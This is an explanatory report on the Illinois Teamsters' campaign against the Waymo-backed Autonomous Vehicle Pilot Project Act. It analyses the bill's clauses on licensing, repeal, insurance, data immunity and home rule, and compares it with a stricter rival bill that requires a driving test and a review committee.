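# The Illinois Teamsters' campaign against the Waymo-backed autonomous vehicle bill

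## The dispute, the parties and how Illinois makes law

On 14 April 2026 the Illinois Teamsters, a union best known for its truck drivers, and the Labor Alliance for Public Transportation, a coalition of more than 30 local unions, announced a partnership to defeat the Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Project Act. The bill would let companies run driverless cars in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and four downstate counties. Waymo, the self-driving car company under Google's parent Alphabet, backs it. Shepherd reported in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (2026) that the bill was still in the Rules Committee of the Illinois House on 16 November. The legislature's last sitting of the year ended on 3 December.

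The unions object to the bill over jobs and safety. In their announcement, they called driverless cars "untested and dangerous products" and described the bill as a danger to middle-class work. Waymo replies that its system never gets tired or distracted. The bill's House sponsor, Representative Kam Buckner, argues that a limited pilot would give the state the data it needs to write good policy.

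The bill the unions oppose is HB 4663, with SB 3392 as its Senate companion. The Center Square's *Illinois unions seek to kill Waymo-friendly bill in Springfield* (2026), a news report on the unions' event, gives these numbers. The Teamsters' release mistakenly gives the House number as HB 5103, which is a different and stricter proposal.

### Robotaxis and the levels of automation

A robotaxi is an autonomous vehicle that carries paying passengers. The passenger orders it through an app, as with Uber or Lyft, and unlocks the doors with a phone when it arrives. A reporter who tried one in Mesa, Arizona, for Axios' *Self-driving cars spotted in Chicago* found that it accelerated confidently and kept up with traffic. Waymo now provides hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week in fifteen American cities, which do not include Chicago. These figures come from Waymo's *It’s time to bring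 safer rides to Illinois* (2026), a paid advertisement that ran on an Illinois politics site in the middle of the autumn session.

SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 a person does the driving, and the car at most gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system also drives only in certain conditions, but if a part fails or the car reaches the limit of those conditions, the system brings it to a safe stop without human help. A Level 5 system would drive without human help on any road and in any weather that a human driver could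 manage.

Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Project Act* (2026), covers only Levels 4 and 5. It defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving: steering, braking, and watching for and reacting to hazards, but not choosing the destination. A system's operational design domain is the places, roads, weather and hours that engineers designed it for.

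That domain matters a good deal in Illinois because of the winters. In April, *Waymo begins testing in Chicago as bill seeks to legalize autonomous vehicles* (Abou-Rizk, 2026) listed only Arizona, California, Florida, Georgia and Texas, all mostly warm, as states where Waymo ran its full service. The company has since added Denver. A Waymo spokesperson told Abou-Rizk that it had spent the past two winters testing in cities including Detroit and Buffalo. Waymo built the van-like model it has on Chicago's streets, the Ojai, for winter weather.

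"Testing" covers several activities that news reports often blur together. When a company maps a city, people drive the cars by hand while the sensors record the streets. Later, the automated driving system controls the car while a safety driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The driver's seat is empty only in driverless service. Waymo told Axios in February 2026 that it was mapping Chicago and testing vehicles there as an initial stage of data collection, and Buckner used the phrase "manual testing". Abou-Rizk, writing in April, called the people in the cars safety drivers, which would put the company a step further along. According to Shepherd, humans were still driving the cars and mapping streets in November. The difference between these two stages hardly matters legally, because a licensed person sits at the wheel in both.

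### What Illinois law allows today

The rule that a car in Illinois must have a human driver is hard to find in the legal texts, though news reports generally treat it as settled. Abou-Rizk wrote that a human must drive Waymo's cars for now, and Axios reported that driverless companies would need new legislation.

Under section 6-101 of the Illinois Vehicle Code, "no person" may drive a motor vehicle on a highway without a valid license or permit. The section does not explicitly require a person to be in the car. One could argue that a car with an empty driver's seat has an unlicensed driver, because every moving car has a driver, every driver needs a license, and the state issues licenses only to people. But one could also argue that nobody breaks the rule when no person is driving.

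Legislators on both sides have acted as though section 6-101 might not support their position. The pilot bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's text, would add a subsection that treats an automated driving system as the vehicle's licensed driver whenever it is engaged. That addition would be pointless if the present wording plainly allowed driverless cars. On the other side, Representative Stephanie Kifowit introduced a bill in 2025 to require a human operator in autonomous vehicles, which she would have had little reason to do if the section already plainly required one. Her bill never got a vote, Axios reported.

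The closest thing to an explicit statement is the State of Illinois' *Executive Order 2018-13* (2018), which Bruce Rauner, then governor, issued that October. In the preamble, Rauner declared that Illinois law allows automated vehicles on the roads "with a licensed driver in control of the driving task". This is a governor's description of the law, and the preamble cites no section to support it. The operative part sets up a testing program under the Illinois Department of Transportation. A company that joins must file a form every year listing its vehicles, its operators and the towns where it plans to test. It must also certify that a properly licensed driver will stay in the driver's seat, able to take control. It may begin testing as soon as it has notified the department.

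Participation is voluntary, however, and the only sanction in the order is suspension from the program. The order therefore requires participating companies to use a human driver but does not restrict companies that stay out. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Illinois Autonomous Vehicle Testing Program Act*, would establish a similar program by statute.

Chicago has home rule, which under the Illinois Constitution lets a city regulate its own affairs unless the state withdraws that power. The state has already withdrawn part of it for driverless cars. The Illinois General Assembly's *Powers of local authorities*, section 11-208 of the Vehicle Code, bars local governments, including home rule cities, from passing ordinances that prohibit vehicles with an automated driving system. They may still regulate such vehicles for traffic control, as long as their rules are consistent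 with the Code. Rauner's preamble overstated this provision by saying it gave the state "sole authority" over how automated vehicles operate. Still, Chicago's council could not ban robotaxis even if the pilot bill never passes. The bill would go further and end all local regulation of autonomous vehicles.

None of these three texts contains a general rule that a car must have a human driver. The requirement is a reasonable inference from the licensing section, and Waymo has acted as if it holds. The company has kept people at the wheel in Chicago and lobbied for a new statute, rather than send out empty cars and leave a court to decide what "no person" means.

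### The parties

Waymo started as Google's self-driving car project. It told Shepherd that it was having "productive conversations" with officials and organized labor, and that the right rules would let it invest in hundreds of full-time jobs in the area. Teamsters Joint Council 25, the regional body for the union's locals, leads the opponents in the April announcement. It has more than 125,000 members in Illinois and northwest Indiana, and its president, Tom Stiede, said that elected officials "need to kill" the bill. The union's concerns extend beyond taxis. One of the members in the Teamsters' release drives for the drinks company Keurig Dr Pepper, and the bill's definition of an autonomous vehicle covers any motor vehicle, including trucks. The Labor Alliance for Public Transportation (the alliance) dates from December 2024 and had campaigned on public transit before it took up this bill.

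Buckner, a Chicago Democrat, sponsors the bill in the House, and Senator Michael Hastings sponsors it in the Senate. Hastings describes it as a three-year program that regulators would evaluate before any statewide deployment (*Hastings announces autonomous vehicle pilot legislation to advance safety and innovation*). "We're not trying to jam autonomous vehicles through Springfield," Buckner said in October (Miller, 2026, *Buckner on Giannoulias' self-driving car concerns*).

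The unions that organize rideshare drivers for apps such as Uber and Lyft are also critical, but they do not all want what the Teamsters want. Ronnie Gonzalez of the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers told Abou-Rizk that automation is "going to happen" and that labor should have a say when legislators write the rules. Local 1 of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) has suggested phasing in driverless cars by allowing one into service only when a human driver leaves the app. Its spokesperson complained in October that neither unions nor drivers had been invited to talk. Buckner said the same month that talks with labor advocates and rideshare drivers were under way. Miller quotes both accounts, which are hard to reconcile unless the two sides mean different things by taking part in talks.

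Two groups outside the labor movement also have objections. The Illinois Trial Lawyers Association, whose members represent people with injury claims, wants driverless fleets to carry far more insurance than ordinary motorists. Its president, Tim Cavanagh, told Abou-Rizk that the legislation requires only the minimum coverage. That is not quite true of the pilot bill, which also requires a company to show $1 million of coverage per incident to get its authorization. ABATE of Illinois, a motorcyclists' rights organization, considers the cars a risk to riders and doubts that their cameras and sensors can handle ice, poor lighting and faint lane markings on downstate roads. It has asked for an oversight panel and public data.

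Some parties fall between the two sides. The Active Transportation Alliance, which represents cyclists, pedestrians and transit riders, thinks robotaxis could help on Chicago's South and West sides, where trains and buses are sparse, but it fears more traffic and wants cities to keep some control. Alexi Giannoulias, the Illinois Secretary of State, whose office issues driver's licenses, has called for "guardrails" and protection for working families. He is running for mayor of Chicago and made the comments while accepting SEIU's endorsement, as Miller noted.

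### How a bill passes in Springfield

The Illinois General Assembly, which meets in the state capital, Springfield, has a House of 118 members and a Senate of 59. To become law, a bill normally needs the votes of a majority of all members in each chamber (60 in the House and 30 in the Senate) and then the governor's signature.

Most bills never reach a vote. After a member files a House bill and the clerk reads its title, it goes to the Rules Committee, which the majority party controls. That committee decides whether to send it to a subject committee, where members hear witnesses and vote. If the subject committee approves the bill, it moves to the House floor for amendments and a final vote. The Senate then goes through the same steps, with the Committee on Assignments in place of the Rules Committee.

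Each stage has a deadline, and a bill that misses one goes back to the Rules Committee in the House or to Assignments in the Senate. It can still advance, but only if the committee releases it again. The pilot bill has been sent back in both chambers. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4663* (2026), the official record of the House bill, shows that it left the Rules Committee for a transportation committee on 24 March and returned three days later, after its only hearing was cancelled. Leaders can also move the deadlines. The action list in FastDemocracy's *SB 3392* (2026), a bill-tracking page, shows that they did so repeatedly for the Senate bill during the spring before it went back to Assignments on 15 May.

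Under the Illinois Constitution, a bill that passes after 31 May cannot take effect before 1 June of the following year unless three-fifths of the members of each chamber vote for an earlier date. That requires 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate, so leaders try to finish by the end of May. The pilot bill was written to take effect immediately. From June to December, its sponsors would have needed the larger majorities to pass it in that form, or would have had to accept a delay.

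Legislators return in the autumn for the veto session. Its original purpose is to consider bills the governor has vetoed, but members may take up others, and bills that stall in May often get a second look. Szalinski and Hytrek (2026) wrote in *Glock ban, prescription drug board among measures that stall in final days* that several measures left over from the spring might get one. In October a second look seemed possible for driverless cars too, although Buckner said there was still a lot of work to do.

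The 2026 veto session began on 17 November and resumed after Thanksgiving for its last three days. Miller reported in *Isabel’s morning briefing* (2026) that much of the attention at the end went to a stadium bill meant to keep the Chicago Bears football team in Illinois, which passed on the final day, and to school funding, which lawmakers did not approve.

The next deadline is 13 January 2027, when the two-year term of the current 104th General Assembly ends. The Constitution sets the date by requiring the new legislature to convene on the second Wednesday of January. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and Buckner and Hastings, or someone else, would have to file the pilot bill again under a new number. Leaders can still call members back in the first days of January, and from 1 January a simple majority is again enough for a bill to take effect at once.

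## The Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Project Act, clause by clause

Representative Kam Buckner presents the Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Project Act (the Pilot Project Act) as a way for Illinois to go slowly. Companies will try to bring driverless cars to the state in any case, he argues, so Illinois should find out how they work on its own streets before deciding whether it wants them. "We should have at least three years of data, three years of experience," he said in the Chicago Sun-Times' *Now a veteran of driverless rides, Rep. Buckner touts three-year test* (2026). He contrasted this with California, Arizona and Texas, which in his account simply let the cars in. According to Audacy's *"Driverless" cars for Illinois down the road?*, he told reporters that a lot of states had been "caught flat-footed". (He is wrong about California. Its utilities commission began passenger pilots without fares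 in 2018, years before it allowed paid driverless rides.)

Buckner also argues that robotaxis could connect people to public transit. His example, reported in *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated into public transit* (Malevska, 2026), is the South Side, where he grew up. Many people there live far from a train, and the Red Line extension to 130th Street will not open until 2030. Robotaxis could take them to a station in the meantime. In October he asked the Northern Illinois Transit Authority, the region's new transit agency, to plan for this. Jim Merrell of the Active Transportation Alliance told Malevska that more transit service, reliable buses and bike lanes would solve the same problem more efficiently.

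A cautious state could sensibly want a three-year trial with good data, and the bill is short enough to check whether it would set one up. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, the Senate version, SB 3392, has the same wording as the House version, HB 4663, down to the typing errors, so this section treats them together. In both, a vehicle whose system fails "with either achieve" a safe stop or ask a human driver to take over, and both refer to a label from the time of "ins manufacture".

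### From application to driverless service

A company that wants to run driverless cars first sends the Illinois Department of Transportation a statement of its operational design domain. Section 10 of the bill requires that domain to be within counties that had at least a million people at the last census, Sangamon County, or the counties of Madison, St. Clair and Monroe. Only Cook County meets the population requirement. DuPage, the next largest, had about 933,000 residents in 2020. Sangamon contains Springfield, and the other three counties, which the bill calls the Metro East, are Illinois suburbs of St. Louis.

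Within those borders, the company chooses where to operate. It could offer rides across all of Cook County or only in a few square miles of downtown Chicago, and no clause requires it to serve the neighborhoods that Buckner wants to connect to trains.

The rest of the application is a contact name and address, a certification, a first responder plan and proof of financial responsibility for $1 million per incident. In the certification, the company or the manufacturer states in writing that each vehicle meets four conditions:

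- If the driving system fails, the vehicle reaches a "minimal risk condition", which usually means a safe stop. If a human driver is operating it, it may ask that person to take over instead.
- It is capable of obeying Illinois traffic law "when reasonable to do so", unless the Department has granted an exemption.
- It bears the federal safety certification label, if federal law requires one.
- It has at least the liability insurance that Illinois law requires.

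The second condition is probably meant for cases such as a delivery truck blocking a lane, where a sensible driver would cross the center line to get around it. But the bill does not specify who decides what is reasonable.

In the first responder plan, the company tells police and firefighters how to reach its support staff while the cars are running, how to move or tow a vehicle, and how to recognize that it is driving itself. The company also includes any information about other hazards that it considers necessary. Neither the Department nor a local fire chief has to approve the contents.

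Once the Department has verified that an application is "complete and accurate", it must approve the application within 10 days. The bill's wording is ambiguous about when the 10 days begin. If they run from the day the application arrives, officials have time to check that every document is there but little else. If they run from the end of verification, the Department could take longer and might use the word "accurate" to ask for evidence behind the certification. But the bill doesn't require a company to supply such evidence. It also doesn't require a road test or a review of the company's crash record elsewhere, and it states no ground for refusing a complete application.

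Buckner told Malevska that the legislation would not put autonomous vehicles on the streets immediately. That is likely in practice, since Waymo was still mapping Chicago by hand in November. Legally, though, the wait could be less than two weeks, because the bill takes effect as soon as it becomes law and does not require companies to run their cars with safety drivers first.

An authorization never expires. The holder must tell the Department within 30 days of any material change to the information in its application, and section 15(f) lets the Department suspend, revoke or cancel the authorization immediately if it does not. The bill gives no other ground for suspension. The Department must restore the authorization within 10 business days of receiving the updated papers.

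The Department could not suspend a company during the pilot solely because its cars began passing stopped school buses, as Waymo's reportedly did in Austin, Texas. A lawyer for the state might argue that the fault had made the company's certification untrue, that this was a material change, and that the company had failed to report it within 30 days. Even if a court agreed, the company could get its authorization back by filing a corrected document. Running a vehicle that does not meet the four conditions would breach section 15(a), but the bill sets no penalty for doing so.

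In WTTW's television discussion *Are Self-Driving Cars Coming to Illinois?* (2026), Josh Witowski, a lobbyist for the motorcyclists' group ABATE of Illinois, complained that laws in other states gave officials no way to recall the cars from the road. The Pilot Project Act has nearly the same defect. Buckner replied that the vehicles may be self-driving but are not self-regulating, yet his bill comes close to letting them regulate themselves, at least at the point of entry.

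### The software as licensed driver

Section 20 treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's licensed driver. The system also satisfies "electronically" any physical act the law requires of a driver. This rule covers only compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws, so it does not stop an injured person from suing the company.

Section 20 is broader than the rest of the bill. The application process covers autonomous vehicles, meaning Levels 4 and 5, but section 20 applies to any motor vehicle with an automated driving system, which the bill defines in a way that also includes Level 3. The owner of a private Level 3 car, who may look away from the road but must take over on request, would apparently not be the driver under traffic law whenever the system was on.

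The bill leaves unclear who would get the ticket if a robotaxi ran a red light. Section 20 makes the software the driver, but software cannot pay a fine or appear in traffic court, and the bill does not pass the citation on to the owner or the authorization holder. Senator Michael Hastings, the Senate sponsor, promised in his announcement that operators "would be held accountable". Naming the party responsible for traffic violations would have made the bill clearer.

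Other clauses adapt ordinary vehicle law. An autonomous vehicle's Illinois registration or title must identify it as autonomous. Vehicles that always drive themselves do not need equipment for a human driver, which would help companies such as Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel. Section 35 still lets a licensed person drive an autonomous vehicle that has normal controls, so the mapping now under way in Chicago could continue.

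The bill's definition of an autonomous vehicle has no weight limit, and no clause confines the pilot to passenger service, so a driverless tractor-trailer would qualify on the same terms as a robotaxi. This is unlikely to be an oversight in the Senate, where Senator Michael E. Hastings named Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, among the companies he had in mind. However, the five counties form three separate areas, so during the pilot a truck going from Chicago to the St. Louis suburbs would have to cross several counties where it could not drive itself. It could still make local deliveries and short hauls within Cook County or the Metro East, work that Teamsters members do.

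### Three years, and a repeal that comes sooner

Section 10(c) allows the Department to open the whole state to autonomous vehicles by administrative rule "after a period of 3 years following the effective date". The Department must first determine that the pilots have demonstrated "safety and operational readiness". Legislators would not vote on this step, but a joint committee of the two chambers reviews such rules and can block them.

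Section 55 repeals the Act on 1 January 2029, so the statewide clause, as written, can never operate. The Department could authorize statewide service only three years after the Act took effect, which means the Act would have had to take effect by 1 January 2026. Buckner filed the bill on 28 January 2026. If it had taken effect on 1 June 2026, the Department could have authorized statewide service from 1 June 2029, five months after the repeal. If it took effect on 1 February 2027, the three years would end on 1 February 2030, thirteen months after the repeal.

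The "three-year pilot" would also be shorter than three years. It would have lasted two years and seven months if it had started in June 2026, and it would last 23 months if it started in February 2027.

The repeal date probably came from an earlier bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 2264* (2025), a version of the Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Project Act filed on 7 April 2025, has the same repeal date but no clause on statewide service. If that version had become law at the end of May 2025, it would have allowed about three years and seven months of operation. Whoever drafted the 2026 bill seems to have added the three-year clause and kept the old date. The sponsors may instead have wanted a firm end date so that the legislature would have to return to the subject, but in that case the statewide clause serves no purpose. A one-line amendment would settle the matter,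 but the Illinois General Assembly's record of the House bill lists no amendments.

The repeal might also leave in force the rule that the software counts as a licensed driver, which could be a bigger problem. Section 55 repeals "this Act". The rule appears in section 20, but section 60 also adds it to the Illinois Vehicle Code, a separate and permanent statute, as a new subsection with no end date. On one reading, the repeal would remove the application process, the insurance proof and the five-county limit but keep the licensing rule across Illinois. A company could then argue that driverless cars were legal statewide without authorization. A court might instead decide that "this Act" includes the bill's changes to the Code. Opponents who are relying on the 2029 repeal date should probably ask for an end date in the new subsection too.

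### A test without a fleet limit or a measure of success

Buckner has described the pilot several times as small. In February he spoke on WTTW of putting "a certain number of these cars in the street", and in October he told Malevska that he was asking for "a very controlled program with a certain number of cars on the road". The bill contains no such number. An authorization covers as many vehicles as the company can certify and insure, any number of companies may apply, and the Department has no power to set a ceiling. A company's statement of its operational design domain would not limit fleet size either, since that term covers places, roads and conditions.

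The limited data that companies must report are a bigger problem for the sponsors' case, because gathering data is the reason for having a pilot. According to WTTW News' *Illinois Legislator Looks to Pave Road for Potential Self-Driving Car Pilot Program* (2026), Buckner called the program "a test drive" that would let the state gather information on safety, liability and labor. Section 25 requires companies to report crashes under the same article of the Vehicle Code as other motorists. They do not have to tell the state how many miles their cars drove, how often the cars stopped in traffic, how often remote staff assisted or how many people took rides.

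Without the number of miles driven, even a full list of crashes would not give a crash rate. The bill also provides for no study of traffic congestion or jobs, although the Chicago Sun-Times wrote that the pilot would gather information on both. The bill's crash-reporting requirements add nothing to the duties other road users already have, though Hastings' announcement called them "strict".

The state could get some of the missing information from the crash reports that federal regulators collect on automated vehicles, from figures the companies publish, and from registration records, which would show roughly how many of the cars were based in Illinois. The sponsors' best argument is that section 10(c) gives the Department leverage. A company that wanted to expand statewide would need the Department to find its pilot safe, and the Department could refuse to do so until it had seen the data.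 But the early repeal removes this incentive, because it would take effect before any company could ask to expand. Even if the date were corrected, the bill would still lack a benchmark for "safety and operational readiness", which could mean fewer injuries per mile than human drivers or only that three years had passed without a major controversy.

Steinke (2026), in the opinion article *Will Illinois lawmakers let Waymo "Move fast and break things" in Chicago?*, treated the pilot as a literal experiment. Steinke used to work in clinical and psychological research, where studies often need approval from a review board and consent from participants. Unlike a robotaxi's passenger, a cyclist in the next lane has not chosen to take part in the trial. Steinke conceded that nobody could collect consent from everyone on a street, and concluded that independent oversight and public input have to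 take its place. Road testing has never followed the rules of medical research, and teenagers with learner's permits also practice around people who haven't consented. But if the bill is justified as a way for Illinois to learn something, it matters that under this text the companies would do most of the learning.

Buckner's claims about workers also go beyond the text. After Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias called for guardrails and protection for working families, Buckner answered that "it's actually in the bill", as Miller reported. The bill does include some guardrails, such as the certification, the insurance and the first responder plan, but it has no clause on wages, displacement, retraining, local hiring or the location of remote staff. Bailey Koch-Farwana of SEIU Local 1 correctly said that nothing in the legislation regulates the replacement of drivers. Buckner said in the same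 exchange that he was working these concerns into a final proposal, so he may have had a later draft in mind. NPR Illinois (2026) had reported in April that he thought much work remained on safety, insurance and job losses.

### How much insurance

The trial lawyers' complaint that the bill requires only minimum coverage is true of Section 15(a)(4) but overlooks Section 15(b)(5). Section 15(a)(4) requires each vehicle to have at least the liability coverage required by Illinois law. For an ordinary car, that is $25,000 for one person's injuries, $50,000 for all injuries in a crash and $20,000 for property damage, which would cover little of the cost of a serious collision. Section 15(b)(5) adds $1 million in coverage per incident.

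The bill's $1 million coverage requirement is roughly in line with what Illinois already requires for an Uber or Lyft trip with a passenger on board, the service robotaxis compete with. The lawyers' underlying point is still partly valid, because one crash that badly hurts several people can produce claims far above $1 million. A loaded truck can also do more harm than a taxi, but the required amount does not rise with the size of the vehicle or the fleet.

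The company itself would owe any damages above that figure. A victim could expect Waymo to pay, since Alphabet backs it, but a small company with few assets might go bankrupt first. The bill would admit both on the same terms. It also accepts self-insurance, under which a company shows that it can pay claims from its own funds.

Tim Cavanagh, the trial lawyers' president, also told WTTW News that "a tech company" wrote HB 4663 in an attempt to regulate itself, but he did not name the company. Waymo supports the bill, and its reliance on self-certification suits the industry, but neither fact shows who drafted it.

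### Evaluation data and the right to sue

The cars constantly record their surroundings, and section 45 protects their makers from lawsuits over the recordings. "Evaluation data" means any data processed to support the testing, development, operation, safety or improvement of driving systems, expressly including images, video and audio of people. A manufacturer of a vehicle or driving system may process such data to develop its technology and cannot be sued for damages for doing so, even under state laws that require a person's consent.

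This most affects the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which the bill does not name. The act is among the strictest biometric privacy laws in the United States. It requires a private company to get a person's written release before collecting a face scan, a voiceprint or certain other biological identifiers. People can sue over a violation without proving further harm, and can recover $1,000, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly. Class actions under the act have cost technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

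Ordinary photographs are not biometric identifiers, so filming a street is not in itself a violation. The legal risk begins when software measures the faces in the footage. A driving system might do something like that to judge whether a pedestrian has seen the car, and some kind of exemption is practical because no company could collect a signed release from everyone on Michigan Avenue. But Section 45 is broader than this problem requires. It is not limited to the five counties, to authorization holders or to people in public places, so it would also cover recordings of passengers inside the car, who could easily give or refuse consent in the app.

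To keep its immunity, the manufacturer must not use the data to identify a specific individual and must keep the data reasonably secure. Only the state's Attorney General may enforce these duties, under consumer fraud law. Courts could rule either way on whether a pedestrian who believes that a manufacturer identified people can sue under the biometric law. A manufacturer that breaks the conditions loses its immunity, so the pedestrian should be able to sue, but to win, the pedestrian would have to prove a breach that only the Attorney General may enforce. The immunity would not cover data used for another purpose, such as advertising.

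The definition of evaluation data also includes "real-time perception" and "collision avoidance". A company sued after a crash might argue that the claim was about how its software processed such data. The argument looks weak, because the protection applies only to processing for development, and carrying a passenger is not development. In a pilot program, however, the line between service and development is not very clear. A sentence stating that section 45 does not affect injury claims would rule out this argument.

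### What changed from the 2025 version

The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *HB2264* (2025), shows that the earlier version had a Republican sponsor. Representative Tony McCombie filed HB 2264 in January 2025 as a placeholder that made a technical change to the Vehicle Code, and a committee passed it 12–0 in that form. On 7 April Representative Brad Stephens took over the bill and filed House Amendment 1, which replaced the whole text with the pilot program. Four days later the bill and the amendment were back in the Rules Committee.

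| | House Amendment 1 to HB 2264 (April 2025) | HB 4663 and SB 3392 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Counties | Cook and Sangamon | Cook, Sangamon, Madison, St. Clair and Monroe |
| Start of service | Once the company files its statement | After the Department's approval, due within 10 days |
| Proof of coverage | $5 million | $1 million per incident |
| Suspension over safety | Possible, after notice and time to fix the fault | No provision |
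| Traffic tickets | May go to whoever filed the company's statement | No provision |
| Fares | Expressly allowed | No provision |
| Consent laws on data | Do not apply | No lawsuits, but a ban on identifying individuals |
| Local rules | None on pilot projects | None on any autonomous vehicle |
| Statewide service | No provision | By Department rule after three years |
| Repeal | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2029 |

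The older text gave the state more power over a company once its cars were on the road. If the Department found that a vehicle was not in "safe mechanical condition" and endangered people, it could send a notice and set a period for repairs, then suspend or restrict the vehicle if the company did not make them. The procedure was slow and had no emergency stop, and a company might have disputed whether bad software is a mechanical fault. But it made danger to the public a reason for suspension, which the 2026 bill does not.

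The 2026 bill is better in other respects. It requires an approval, however quick, and its data clause at least forbids identifying people. The insurance figures are hard to compare because the 2025 amendment did not specify that its $5 million applied to each incident. For a single severe crash, though, the 2025 requirement was plainly stronger.

### Who regulates the cars in Chicago

Section 50 would give the state sole control over autonomous vehicles. They would be "governed exclusively by this Act", the Department would be the only state agency to carry it out, and "a home rule unit may not regulate autonomous vehicles". The section cites a provision of the Illinois Constitution that lets the legislature reserve a power to the state by a simple majority. That provision does not cover taxes, so Chicago could probably still tax robotaxi rides.

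The bill has no opt-in for cities. Section 50 bars them from deciding whether to authorize driverless vehicles and from setting their own safety rules, so the Chicago City Council would have no vote on either. But the Chicago Sun-Times wrote in February that Chicago and other municipalities would still have to do both, and 94.7 WLS, a Chicago radio station, reported that cities would have to opt in. The station quoted Buckner on possible interest from Rosemont, a suburb beside O'Hare airport whose mayor, Brad Stephens, sponsored the 2025 version of the bill. Perhaps Buckner was describing an amendment he meant to offer.

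Present law prevents the council from banning the cars but gives it some power to regulate them for traffic control. Merrell wants to keep that power so that a city can stop the cars from obstructing bus stops and bike lanes. Under section 50, Chicago could not close a street to robotaxis during a festival or tell them where to pick up passengers near a stadium unless it made the same rule for all vehicles. Even then, a company might cite the words "governed exclusively by this Act" to challenge the rule, though a court would probably hesitate to excuse it from ordinary parking rules.

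Alderman Daniel La Spata, who chairs the council's Committee on Pedestrian and Traffic Safety, told the Sun-Times that the loss of home rule was his biggest concern. He feared that the city would be unable to respond if the cars hurt people. He did not reject the technology but wanted hearings on its strengths and weaknesses.

There is a practical case for statewide rules on vehicle design and licensing, because Cook County has more than 130 municipalities and a robotaxi that had to change its behavior at each border would be of little use. But that does not justify denying Chicago any influence over where the cars stop, especially when the Department would have so little power. La Spata's fear would carry less weight if the Department could suspend a company for unsafe driving. Under section 15(f) it could not, so a dangerous fault might leave both the city and the state waiting for the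 company to act.

The Active Transportation Alliance has pointed to an alternative bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated Driving Systems Development Act* (2026), which would create a review committee within the Department and require permits and a driving test.

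## The stricter rival bill, with a driving test and union seats

The Automated Driving Systems Development Act (the Development Act) would also open part of Illinois to driverless cars, but each car would first need approval from a state committee and have to pass a driving test. Representative Michael J. Kelly filed it in the House on 2 February 2026 as HB 4789, and again three days later as HB 5103. Senator Patrick Joyce filed the Senate version, SB 3308. The three bills match in the Illinois General Assembly's texts, except that only HB 5103 has an end date, 1 January 2030.

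ABATE of Illinois, the motorcyclists' group, describes the contents of HB 4789 and SB 3308 as regulations "proposed by ABATE of Illinois" in a press release reprinted in Miller (2026), *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis*. The group was polling residents on some of these ideas in January, before Kelly filed anything. It is less clear who wrote the wording, but the bill reserves a committee seat for a motorcycle rights organization and includes the oversight panel and public data that ABATE has asked for.

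### From application to permit

Before applying, a company must publish its plan for firefighters and explain how police can get its instructions for handling the cars. The firefighting plan is much more specific than the one in Buckner's bill. It must show where the electrical cables run, what the battery contains, how to disconnect the power and what to use on a fire.

The company then applies to the Secretary of State, with a separate application and a $2,500 fee for each vehicle, so a fleet of 200 cars would cost $500,000 in fees. Each application describes the car down to its color and software version. It also sets out the operational design domain: a map within Cook, Madison and St. Clair counties, a weekly timetable, a top speed, the types of road, and the wind, cloud cover and precipitation in which the car would drive.

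The company must accept in writing that it will get the traffic ticket if the car breaks the law while driving itself, a point the Pilot Project Act leaves open. It must also accept that it is "the financially responsible party" after any crash, whether or not the system was engaged. Read literally, that would make Waymo pay when a drunk driver hits a stopped robotaxi. The clause may only be meant to spare victims an argument over whether software or an employee was driving, but it is not limited to such disputes.

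Next, the Secretary of State sends the application to a review committee in the Department of Transportation. Five of its eleven members come from state government: two from the Department, two from the Secretary of State's office and one from the State Police. The other six seats go to the car industry, trucking companies, cyclists and pedestrians, motorcyclists, a public transit union, and a union of drivers with commercial licenses for heavy trucks and buses. A Teamsters local could apply for that last seat. Rideshare drivers, whose work robotaxis would replace most directly, have no seat of their own, and neither do cities.

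The committee has 60 days to recommend approval, denial, or approval with a changed operational design domain. The Secretary of State cannot issue a permit unless the committee has recommended approval, and must suspend a permit if the committee recommends suspension. The two union members could not block a company alone, and even with the members representing cyclists and motorcyclists, they would have only four of the eleven votes. The bill leaves the committee's procedures to the Department.

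If a recommendation is late, nothing happens automatically, so a company would have to wait. The committee does not have to meet monthly until all eleven members are in place, so a single vacancy could hold up the program.

The car would also have to pass a driving test with its automated system engaged throughout. The Secretary of State would design the test to standards similar to those for a Class D license, Illinois's ordinary driver's license. The test would take place on a closed course, or on a tightly controlled road with a way to shut the car down instantly.

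It is fair to ask a driverless car to pass roughly the same road test as a sixteen-year-old, but the test would show little about how the car handles rare situations. An ordinary road test is short, and Waymo's cars, which already carry passengers in other cities, would probably do well on it. It would catch a failure to stop for school buses only if the examiners included a school bus.

Read literally, the bill requires every car in a fleet to take the driving test, even if all of them run identical software. Yet it doesn't require a new test when the company changes that software, although its reporting rules plainly account for new versions. Testing each model and each major software update would make more sense.

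The bill leaves unclear whether trucks could take part. The definition covers any motor vehicle at Level 4 or 5, and the committee has seats for trucking companies and commercial drivers. However, section 10(d) requires every vehicle to meet federal safety standards for passenger vehicles, which might exclude a tractor-trailer. If trucks do qualify, they would take a test modeled on the one for a car license.

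### Suspension and revocation

The Secretary of State must suspend a permit if that office, the State Police or the Department finds that the vehicle endangers the public. The company then has 30 days to fix the problem and explain how it did so. It loses the permit if the Secretary of State finds the repair inadequate or if the permit is suspended more than twice.

This gives the state the power over unsafe driving that Buckner's bill lacks. ABATE said in its release that it wanted independent testing before a car returns to the road after a failure such as passing stopped school buses. But under the bill, the Secretary of State may restore a permit based on the company's explanation, without another test.

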